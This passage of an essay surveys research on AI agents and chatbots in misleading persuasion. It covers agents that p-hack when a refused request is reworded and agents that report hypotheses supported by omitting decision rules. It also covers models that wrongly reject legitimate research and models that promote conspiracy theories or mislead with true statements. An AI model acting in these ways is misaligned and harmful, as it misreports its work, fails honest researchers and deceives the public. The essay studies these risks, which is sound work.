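A third experiment helps to separate these explanations. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, 20 times each on the same immigration question, using closely related survey data. When given an anti-immigration belief, the agents changed their methods but reached the same estimates and verdicts overall. They did not move towards the methods that anti-immigration human researchers had used to get their results. So the immigration data alone can't explain the large effect in the experiment with ten rounds. The number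 of models can't explain it either, since Claude Code fitted an average of 53 per run without being required to. The most likely causes are therefore the repeated reminders and the requirement to pick a single winner, although nobody has tested them separately.

This distinction matters little in practice to an elite. Mentioning a preferred conclusion to an AI system may not corrupt the analysis, but an organisation that wants a particular answer can tell the system to try many analyses and then choose among the results. It can also run an unbiased agent many times and keep the result it likes best. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents' results varied considerably because they made different analytical choices.

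The choice of model can also affect the result. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, different language models with the same persona sometimes supported the hypothesis at very different rates. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, in 70% of its runs, while Codex almost never did. If thousands of researchers rely on one tool, its tendencies will affect all their findings, without anybody intending it. Anthropic raised the same concern in its report on how quantitative social scientists use such agents, based on a survey of 1,260 of them in early 2026.

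### Which requests the models refuse

Developers train their models to decline some dishonest requests, which could make specification search harder. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a 2026 test of this by Asher and colleagues, who used two coding agents and four published political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But a differently worded request led them to search systematically through possible statistical models. They inflated the results most where the research design left the most choices open.

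That last finding fits the number of analyses an agent can choose from, which is far larger for a survey of many countries over 30 years than for a randomised trial with one outcome. Misleading economic narratives tend to rest on data that, like the survey, can be analysed in many ways.

Instructions can also change the written conclusion with little effect on the estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly told AI agents to favour results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its reports that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. It did this mostly by leaving out the rule for judging whether the estimates supported the hypothesis, for example that four of six must be negative and significant. A critic can catch this kind of distortion by comparing the conclusion with the estimates, but somebody who reads only the conclusion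 will miss it.

These experiments all pushed the agents towards finding an effect, whereas tobacco and oil companies mostly needed doubt about an effect that existed. Balani and Panda tested pressure in both directions. They wrote summaries of four invented studies: one that had found a real effect, one whose apparent effect had another explanation, one sound study that had found nothing, and one that was too small to settle anything. They asked a language model to interpret each summary 30 times under each of four instructions, which asked for a neutral reading, an honest reading, harsh criticism, or signs of significance.

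When asked to criticize the real effect harshly, the model gave a factually wrong account in 29 of 30 responses, usually by treating a sound result as suspect. When asked to look for significance in the study that was too small, it got all 30 wrong. Unexpectedly, most of these responses declined to claim an effect but then said too confidently that there was none. An AI judge found that only five of all 480 responses made a result sound better than it was, so the model was much better at avoiding false discoveries than false doubt.

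The experiment is small, with one invented summary for each type of study, and a language model labelled the answers. Asking only for criticism is also normal before submitting a paper. But a company could make the same request to get a page of respectable objections to a study of its product.

The best comparison gives little sign that more capable models behave better. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, tested 18 versions of models from five developers on multiple-choice questions about research requests. Half of the requests involved misconduct, and the rest looked similar but were legitimate. Without any pressure, the models averaged 75 out of 100 on each half. When a named senior colleague urged them to go along, their average on the misconduct half fell to 69. Vaguer institutional pressure mainly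 made them reject legitimate work, and their average on that half fell to 61. One of the smaller models scored highest, and letting a model reason at length before answering made no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons, raised the score in one and lowered it in the other.

The scoring may make the models look worse than they are. Tripathi and colleagues counted a model as failing if it recognised that something was wrong but chose the wrong label from a list of 19, so a score of 69 doesn't mean that a model would assist with 31% of frauds. Their results on legitimate requests are still bad for honest researchers, who lose a useful assistant when it mistakes ordinary work for cheating.

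Some models will also help with outright fabrication. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports a test in which researchers sent models requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. xAI's Grok-4 at first resisted some of the fraudulent requests but in one case complied with a request for a paper based on made-up results. An interested party with competent staff would have little reason to fabricate data, because fabrication can be exposed and can end careers, whereas a well-chosen analysis of real data is hard to fault. For the same reason, it would be difficult to discover that a company had used agents to find such an analysis, and all the evidence here comes from researchers' own experiments.

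### Measuring how unusual a result is

Researchers usually guard against specification search by preregistering their studies, which means publishing the analysis plan before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains why this fails when a language model does part of the research. The model is always available, so a researcher can run the whole analysis, revise it until it gives the wanted result and only then register the plan. The remedy in the title is to register a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. Preregistration has the same weakness with public datasets, because anyone can analyse them before registering a plan.

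Miao and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on anybody's promise. A p-value answers the question of how often chance would produce a result this extreme if researchers collected new data and analysed it in the same way. Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, keeps the data and varies the analysis. It is the probability that a reasonable analysis, drawn from all those that someone might have chosen, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t is the reported result, then

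m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t).

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. Suppose 66 of 4,392 reasonable analyses give a result at or below the published one. That is 1.5%, which is doubled to give an m-value of 0.03. If researchers picked their analyses at random from these, 5% of published results would have an m-value below 0.05.

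Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution with a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs and one neutral persona. Many agents with these personas then analyse the data, and the researchers record every model the agents fit and which ones they choose to report. An AI reviewer removes the models with major errors, and the remaining models form the reference distribution. For the immigration question, 4,392 of over 6,000 models passed this review, and the total cost was about $100.

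The middle 95% of the surviving analyses had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, ranging from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the margin of error in a typical paper on this question would leave out most of the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then compared 897 results from the 42 human teams with this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, where random choice would give 5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also have arisen without selective reporting, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and such a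 model can give an unusual result even if nobody searched for one.

The test depends on which agents and prompts produce the distribution, though this seems to be a minor problem here. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with Codex, the two versions agreed on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05.

The m-value has more serious limitations. A low m-value can't distinguish a cherry-picked analysis from an unusually good one. If most researchers ignore an important cause and one team adjusts for it, that team's result will look extreme because it is right. If a whole field's habits lean one way, as critics say of economists' models of climate policy, a slanted result will look typical. The m-value also can't show whether someone made up the data or chose a dataset because others didn't give the result they wanted.

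An advocate can also pass the test. On the immigration question, one group could publish a Z-statistic of −4 and its opponents could publish 2.5. The results would contradict each other, but both would be significant and have m-values above 0.05. Anyone with $100 can compute the distribution first and then report the most favourable result that will not attract attention. The test would still limit how far advocates could exaggerate. If they had to publish the whole distribution beside their result, readers would see how much the answer depended on the analysis.

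The records that agents leave can also help detect p-hacking. Bertran and colleagues gave an AI auditor the full transcript of each run, including the failed attempts. It rejected 57% of the runs by agents that had been encouraged to p-hack, compared with 23% of those by neutral agents. Rejecting these runs narrowed the difference between the groups' results but did not eliminate it. The researchers recommend publishing the exact prompts with any AI-generated analysis. That would help with careless researchers, but a determined organisation could run 50 agents and publish only the prompt and transcript of the one that gave the result it wanted.

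### Publishing only some of the studies

The same trick works with whole studies, even when there is no flexibility in the analysis. In a hypothetical laboratory test, half of all untreated animals fall ill, and a certain chemical raises the figure to 60%. If the manufacturer tests the chemical on 1,000 animals in a single large study, about 600 will fall ill, and there is practically no chance that fewer than half will.

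If the company runs 100 studies of ten animals each, the chance that fewer than five animals fall ill in any one study is about 17%. The company can therefore expect about 17 studies in which the chemical seems, by luck, to protect the animals, with an average illness rate of 36%. It publishes those and leaves the other 83 unpublished. Every published study is genuine, and inspecting its methods would reveal no flaw.

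How much damage this does depends on how people read the evidence. Suppose independent scientists have published one study of 1,000 animals, 600 of which fell ill. Someone who counts studies sees 17 that favour the chemical and one that doesn't, while someone who pools all the published animals finds that 56% fell ill, which still shows harm.

If studies become ten times cheaper and only the company takes advantage, it can run 1,000 small studies and publish the 166 or so that favour it. The pooled illness rate then falls to 45%, and even the careful reader concludes that the chemical is safe. But if the independent scientists also do ten times as much research, the pooled rate returns to about 57%. Cheaper research therefore helps the company only if it expands its research more than the independent scientists do, or if its audience counts papers instead of pooling their results.

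AI mainly reduces the cost of analysing existing data, not of running new experiments on laboratory animals, and 1,000 analyses of one survey contain no more information than the survey does. The example applies more directly where a language model also produces the data, for instance by reading thousands of news articles and labelling each as hostile or friendly to a policy. Balani and Panda cite Baumann and colleagues, who repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and found that choices such as the wording of the instructions were enough to reverse some statistical conclusions. In such research, a new study requires little more than a new prompt, so an organisation can run hundreds and then choose which to publish.

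## Offering a false explanation of facts everyone can see

A company that publishes only its favourable studies depends on readers not knowing about the others. Economists have shown that persuasion can also work without hiding anything. An elite can win extra support from people who know exactly what it is doing, and can mislead people who have seen all the data.

### Persuading a public that makes no mistakes

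*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must then report the outcome honestly to a judge. The same arithmetic applies to a government that wants support for its policies. Suppose that 30% of the policies it proposes are good. The public knows this and supports a policy only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without further information, the public rejects every policy. If it knew which policies were good, it would support 30% of them.

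The government can do better by commissioning a review with lenient standards. Out of 100 policies, the review recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, so a recommended policy has a 50% chance of being good. That is just enough to convince the public, which supports all 60 recommended policies. If the review were any more lenient, its recommendations would no longer convince anyone.

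The public understands all this and still has no reason to ignore the review, but it also gains nothing from following it, because it is right about 70 policies either way. If it rejected everything, it would be right about the 70 bad policies, while following the review makes it right about 30 good policies and 40 bad ones.

Now suppose that people can use AI tools to learn the truth about some policies for themselves, whatever the review recommends. If they learn it with probability q, regardless of whether the policy is good, support falls to

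0.3q + 0.6(1 − q).

When q is one half, support for the government is 45%. Each increase of ten percentage points in q lowers that support by three percentage points, so independent checking helps even when it is patchy.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the government commits to the review's standards before it knows the results and can't change or hide the results afterwards. If it could hide bad reviews, it would announce a recommendation every time, and a rational public would learn nothing from the announcements and go back to rejecting everything. The second is that the audience is rational and knows both the 30% figure and how lenient the review is. Real voters rarely know either, which gives an elite more room to mislead them than the example suggests.

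### Choosing an explanation after seeing the facts

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies model persuasion, which means changing what people conclude from known facts by explaining those facts differently. The persuader has no control over the facts, which everyone has already seen. The theory assumes that people adopt whichever explanation makes the known facts more likely.

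Suppose that a job-training programme failed in its first two years and succeeded in the next two. In truth nothing about it has changed. It has the same chance of success every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and beforehand every value θ between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)²θ² dθ = 1/30.

With this starting point, the forecast for next year is (S + 1)/(K + 2), where K is the number of relevant years and S is the number of successes among them. Two successes in four years give 3/6, or 50%.

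The minister responsible for the programme has a different explanation, which is that everything changed after year two. If so, the early and late years had separate chances of success, and the probability of the record is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Only the last two years now matter for the forecast, so it rises to 3/4. The minister could also have put the change somewhere else:

| Explanation | Probability of the record | Forecast for next year |
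|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1/30 | 50% |
| Everything changed after year one | 1/24 | 60% |
| Everything changed after year two | 1/9 | 75% |
| Everything changed after year three | 1/24 | 67% |

All three false explanations fit the record better than the true one. The minister's fits more than three times as well, so the audience adopts it, although he has misstated no results. It fits so well because he chose the date of the change after seeing the record. Even if nothing ever changes, a third of four-year records allow an explanation of this kind that both fits better than the truth and gives a more optimistic forecast.

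Someone offering a false explanation can change beliefs only so much, because an explanation that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor who thinks that 20% of investment funds are good and that a fund has a 35% chance of a high return in any year. A broker shows him a fund that did well last year. If the broker claims that only good funds do well, that claim gives last year's return at most a 20% chance, below the 35% under the investor's own view, so he finds his own view more convincing. The broker can raise the investor's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57%. In general, nobody can raise a belief above its starting probability divided by the probability of the facts under the explanation people already hold.

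### Why more data need not help

That limit gets weaker as ambiguous data accumulate, because the exact sequence of results in any long, irregular record is improbable. For example, before seeing any results, the audience gives a probability of 1% to the claim that the training programme succeeds at least 99% of the time. After the four-year record, the minister can raise that probability to at most 1% divided by 1/30, which is 30%. After eight years with four successes, the probability of the exact record is 1/630, and the same calculation gives more than 100%, so there is no longer any limit. An audience willing to consider any explanation could then become certain that the programme almost always succeeds, even though it failed in half of those years.

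Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that no real audience is that open-minded. But a longer record also helps the minister with an audience that will believe in only one change, because eight years offer seven possible dates for it instead of three.

Data that allow only one interpretation protect people from false explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough unambiguous data will defeat any false explanation, but that with enough ambiguous data, a persuader can induce any belief the unambiguous data have not ruled out. Decades of national economic statistics, unlike the results of a large randomised trial, are easy to reinterpret because everything changes at once, so publishing more of them may help an advocate as much as his critics.

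Two analysts found patterns in Amazon's share price in January 2019. One advised buying and the other advised betting on a fall. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculated that the price data were four times as likely under the first analyst's pattern as under the standard view that prices move at random, mainly because he could choose the pattern's boundaries after seeing the prices.

People do seem to judge explanations partly by how well they fit the facts. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) summarises several relevant experiments. Aina and Schneider found that many people rely only on the best-fitting explanation they have heard, and other researchers found that supplying a causal story changes beliefs. Ambuehl and Thysen found that some people chose by fit, while others reasoned from the worst case when they couldn't identify the right explanation. The minister would find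 these cautious listeners harder to win over.

### What a tool that searches explanations adds

Finding the most favourable account of 50 economic series over 40 years takes much more work than finding the best break in a four-year record, which anyone can do with a pencil. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats this work as a main difficulty of persuasion, and argues that the difficulty depends on the computing resources, whether brains or machines, needed to produce a persuasive message. AI agents make this work easier. The search resembles specification search, except that an advocate doesn't need to run new analyses or hide results. He needs only an account that fits the published figures well and supports the conclusion he wants.

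AI also makes it easy to give different people different explanations, because a chatbot can talk to each person privately, while a newspaper advertisement has to give every reader the same explanation. In another example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a broker faces one investor who thinks 20% of funds are good and another who thinks 40% are. The two also interpret past returns differently. Each will invest if he comes to believe the fund is at least 50% likely to be good. The broker can persuade either of them privately, but no single public message persuades both. The explanation that persuades the optimist leaves the pessimist at 38%.

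AI helps the audience because people no longer depend on experts for explanations. The theory assumes that listeners can judge explanations but can't invent them. Anyone who doubts the minister can now ask a language model for ten other explanations of the same record. This won't help much if they then choose the one that fits best, because the minister's explanation fits better than any other in the table.

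They need to know how often such changes happen. Suppose only one programme in ten changes fundamentally during its first four years, and the change is equally likely after year one, two or three. Someone who weighs all four explanations by these odds and by how well they fit the facts should forecast a 54% chance of success, close to the true 50%. If half of all programmes change, the forecast is 63%. A tool that can look up how similar programmes have behaved is therefore more useful to the public than one that can only invent explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold in a weaker form when people average explanations in a similar way.

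### True correlations in a false story

The minister's explanation wins because it fits the facts. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) instead assumes that people are drawn to hopeful narratives. In this model, a narrative is a chain of causes leading from a policy to a result. For example, trade policy affects imports from China, which affect factory jobs. People learn how strong each link is from accurate data, then combine the links.

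Invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Among 100 countries, half have tariffs. Factory employment grew in 25 of the 50 countries with tariffs and in 25 of the 50 without, so tariffs made no difference. Imports surged only in the 25 countries that had no tariffs and whose factory employment fell, perhaps because their factories were already out of date. A politician who favours tariffs can truthfully make these points:

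- Imports never surged in countries with tariffs, but they surged in half of those without.
- Factory employment never grew where imports surged. It grew in 50 of the other 75 countries, or two thirds.

Someone who puts the links together will conclude that employment has a 2/3 chance of growing with tariffs and a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance without them. The real chance is 50% either way. Anyone who compares tariffs directly with jobs will see this, and an AI system could make the comparison in seconds. But a story in which tariffs do nothing offers less hope than one in which they bring back jobs. Eliaz and Spiegler think that voters, like the partisans Kahan and colleagues described, can believe what they prefer without much harm to themselves. If so, voters may ignore a tool that corrects the error.

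*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews work on how large a false correlation a wrong causal model can produce. Suppose that salt has no correlation with length of life, but both are correlated with blood pressure. A researcher who assumes that salt affects blood pressure, which then affects length of life, will multiply those two correlations to estimate the correlation between salt and length of life. Because the true correlation is zero, the squares of the other two can't add up to more than 1, so their product can't exceed 0.5, which is still a strong correlation. With a longer chain of intermediate steps, the false correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1. A tool that searches thousands of possible intermediate steps makes such chains easier to find.

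Burkovskaya and Starkov consider a more careful audience, which accepts a causal claim only when the data rule out every rival explanation it can construct. Suppose that an MBA does nothing for earnings, but that able and sociable people are more likely both to take one and to earn well. A sceptic suspects that high earners choose to take MBAs. A business school can answer him by adding data on job experience, which is unrelated to having an MBA in the whole population but related to it among people with the same pay. If the sceptic knows only about experience, MBAs and pay, the only causal account that fits this pattern is that experience and the MBA each raise pay, so he accepts a false conclusion.

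An employer who wants to correct him has a harder job than the school, which needed only one variable. She has to identify every common cause of MBAs and pay before the apparent effect of the MBA disappears. If she points out only that ability affects both, MBA holders will still earn more than equally able people without MBAs, because social skills also affect both. Real people may be even harder to correct. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* notes that when people learn of another cause for something, they usually reduce their belief in the first by less than they should.

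This form of deception also has limits. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that nobody can persuade such a careful audience that a real cause works backwards. They also assume that the audience sees perfect data on every variable it knows about. A critic who can run an experiment doesn't have to list the common causes. If a lottery decided who got a place on an MBA course, ability and social skills would be about equal among those who got in and those who didn't. AI can help a critic search existing data for common causes, but it can't make a government set tariffs at random.

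### Whether a rival corrects the error

Courts and newspapers rely on the idea that each side will expose the other's errors. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) works out when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided that the audience can verify what the parties disclose. An audience that is well informed about the issue and each party's motives may not need competition, because it can draw conclusions from a party's silence. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed audience, but it can make up for some or all of what the audience lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

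Misleading economic narratives often go unchallenged when they serve a small interest group at the expense of many households, because each household loses too little to pay for a rival study. AI could make such a study cheap enough for a charity or a single journalist to produce.

Even real competitors may prefer to withhold information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies whose products each work well for 20% of patients. Half of all patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. If both companies publish tests showing which patients their drug helps, each sells to 34% of patients, compared with 25% each if neither does. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. So both stay silent, and patients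 learn less than they would if the companies colluded. The problem goes away if each company can test and report on the other's drug. Outsiders who can easily analyse a company's products or claims can therefore provide information that a market full of similar companies may not.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. That was already a strong assumption, and it is harder to defend now that language models can write those messages. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, also found that when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, additional informants can leave an audience worse off, since each may disclose less when others might do it. Analysis that takes less money and effort should reduce that problem.

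All these results concern rivals who supply facts, and the outlook is worse when rivals supply explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that if one persuader wants a belief to rise, another wants it to fall, and the audience will consider any explanation, competition pushes both towards explanations in which the facts were bound to happen anyway. The audience then learns nothing from the facts and keeps its original belief. This suits an elite that only needs inaction, such as a cigarette company facing a public that doesn't yet believe smoking is harmful.

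Critics who insist on the true explanation are at a further disadvantage, because it often includes some randomness and so fits past events imperfectly. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and the correct forecast is a 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. If a critic gives the true explanation, a promoter can still persuade a completely open-minded audience that the chance is 99%. If the critic instead gives a false explanation that fits the record better and happens to yield the correct forecast, the promoter can persuade the audience of at most 76%. But a scientist who did this would be defending a true conclusion with a false argument, and would lose her credibility if anyone noticed.

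Opposing stories also do not necessarily converge on the truth over time. In a foreign-policy example by Eliaz and Spiegler, neither a hard line nor a soft line towards a hostile country affects its regime. Yet public opinion remains divided indefinitely between two false stories, one supporting each policy.

AI makes it easy to appoint a critic when nobody volunteers. A newspaper could ask one AI system to defend a ministry's forecast of what a carbon tax would cost and another to attack it. A reader who knows less than either system could then judge the debate. This could work well even if the forecast depends on 1,000 steps and the reader can check only a few. The critic points to the half of the argument that contains the error, then to the half of that half, and after ten rounds the reader has a single step to check.

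However, the method works only if the critic can locate the error. An expert can make an argument so long, and spread its weaknesses so thinly, that a capable opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step fails. To the judge, that opponent looks just like someone losing the argument. If one step out of 1,000 is faulty and the judge checks 20 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. She could reject any argument she can't check in full, but then she would also have to reject most honest forecasts of what a carbon tax will cost.

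## Persuading people in conversation

Someone who asks a chatbot about a carbon tax may hear only one side, whereas a judge who listens to two AI systems debate the tax hears both. Easily produced persuasion by chatbots would still help the public if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, because both sides could use AI equally and the side with the true claim would have a stronger case. A truth advantage is the extra persuasive effect, if any, of arguing for the truth.

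### One model arguing both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 then exchanged messages with a language model, usually for five to ten minutes, and rated their confidence again. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers wanted undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory.

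The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, and found nearly the same effects, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The safeguards made little difference because the model still tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. An automated fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the model was about as persuasive when promoting falsehoods as when correcting them.

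In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, a difference in favour of the truth that the averages don't show. Promoting a theory mostly convinced people that there might be something in it, while attacking one led a smaller number to more or less give it up. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger is fanatics, but less so if it is a cigarette company, which only needs to create doubt.

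In the first two experiments, people also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed. But when the researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the model had followed its instructions, the model arguing against the theories got higher ratings. The pooled conversations include some with newer models and with a version of GPT-4o that had to be truthful, so people's opinion of a misleading model may depend a good deal on which model it is.

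After the second rating, everyone in the misleading condition talked to another model, which had the full transcript and corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. So a false belief acquired from a chatbot minutes earlier isn't hard to dislodge. But participants had just read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and the correcting model could see the first model's instructions. An elite that used a chatbot to mislead people would not provide such a notice or share the chatbot's instructions.

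### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint, which is an instruction or training for a model to use only accurate claims when it argues. They did this with a few lines in the system prompt. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one, about two thirds less than in the first experiment. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% with the ordinary model to 6%.

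The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it made little attempt to argue for it, and often ended up arguing the opposite as it laid out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model did make the case, but had 64% of the ordinary model's effect. Costello and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had not registered this experiment separately.

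The 64% is the worrying part, and it looks like paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could suggest that a government staged an attack on its own citizens by mentioning that officials had received warnings, that some of the files are still secret, and that other governments have staged attacks in the past. It would leave out how many false warnings officials receive every week and why the files are secret, and the listener would draw the conclusion. If all the statements are true, a fact-checker has no false sentence to mark.

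Outright lies seem to have added less than one might expect. In the first two experiments, where the model was free to invent evidence, belief still rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. A trade association would want to avoid lies anyway because of the legal and reputational risks, and its assistant could mislead people about a carbon tax without lying by describing only the tax's true costs.

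The fourth experiment compared four leading models from early 2026, each with its developer's usual safeguards and with explicit permission to invent evidence. The figures below are for conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote it | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
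| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations, whatever its instructions said. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that usually won't argue for the theory on request. It does little to stop a client who wants such a model, because he can use one of the other three. Among those three, the model that lied least also persuaded most. This is consistent with lying not being the main reason the models persuade people, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

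### Wrong advice without feedback

People have some warning about conspiracy theories, since most know that others regard them as disreputable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions without that reputation. Participants answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, one of them correct. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser, a language model, and could change their answers. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much the adviser's record mattered.

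The model's track record mattered only if people found out about it. In the third experiment, the model ended by arguing for the wrong answer to a puzzle that the participant had already answered correctly, with about 95% confidence. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation. The model persuaded 67% of them if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Of those who got no feedback, it talked 38% out of their correct answer after being right four times and 48% after being wrong four times, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with puzzles that people were unsure about, the consistently wrong model persuaded 89% of those without feedback and the consistently right one persuaded 90%.

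Those figures come from psychology undergraduates, a few dozen in each group, who faced no penalty for getting the puzzles wrong. They probably overstate how easily a model could talk someone out of a belief she had acted on for years. But a message that gave an answer without reasons changed only 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for a conversation. This suggests that the students were persuaded largely by the arguments, including wrong ones, and weren't simply deferring to a machine.

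Jones and colleagues then combined the trials from all four experiments in which the model's record could not have influenced the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the model was only about one percentage point more successful when it argued for the truth than against it. Among people who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. People who were confidently right were hard to persuade, but the model could persuade unsure people about equally well in either direction. This may explain why Costello and colleagues, who deliberately recruited unsure people, found no truth advantage on average.

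It also bears directly on economic narratives. Very few voters are 90% confident about how bond purchases affect output, and they don't find out whether they were right. The researchers mention three reasons why feedback fails, and all three tend to apply to economic questions. The answer may come late, as with advice about a pension. It may be mixed up with the effects of other events, so that when growth picks up after a tax cut, nobody can say how much the tax cut caused. Or it may never come, as with the central banks' bond purchases. Feedback on scientific claims varies more. If an assistant gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, the first chemist who heats it will notice, but if it plays down the danger of a weak carcinogen, it may be 20 years before anybody notices, and no single patient will ever be able to show that it was wrong about him.

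Listeners have some protection even when they can't judge an assistant's claims themselves, because a few people usually know the right answer and can test the assistant and warn the rest.

Some falsehoods are also hard for the model to defend. One puzzle concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. It reaches half its final size on day nine, but the model sometimes had to argue for day five. In 54% of those conversations, it stopped defending day five and gave the correct answer. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, since the doubling is easy to check day by day. For 11 of the 30 puzzles, though, the model never stopped defending the false answer.

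More capable models may be less likely to concede an argument. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, and the fourth used the newer GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle and some others that caused trouble before the fourth experiment, but even on the remaining puzzles, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it was defending a false answer. When defending falsehoods, GPT-5 also made more use of statements that were misleading but not false. Human raters found these hard to identify, and agreed with each other much less about them than about plain falsehoods.

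### How strong the effect is

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes probably the largest public experiment on the subject, published in *Science* in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and others. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% to 52% more than with a single written message, depending on the model. Models were more persuasive when they packed their answers with facts, but tailoring answers to the listener's attitudes and background, which people have worried about for years, made little difference.

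*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a human comparison for a 10-point shift. The study set AI models against people with various degrees of skill, all trying to move British participants towards a given policy. The most impressive of these people were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted attitudes by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

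The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which may have been luck, but the gap remained. An ordinary AI reply ran to almost 300 words and arrived at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the AI had to write at the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

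The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This comparison is loose because it uses only 13 averages, but other evidence in the experiment is consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

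A listener who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check them and seems to be persuaded by how many there are, which casts doubt on the idea that listeners will sort good arguments from bad. Volume helps honest advocates too, but dishonest ones can produce it more easily because their claims don't have to be true.

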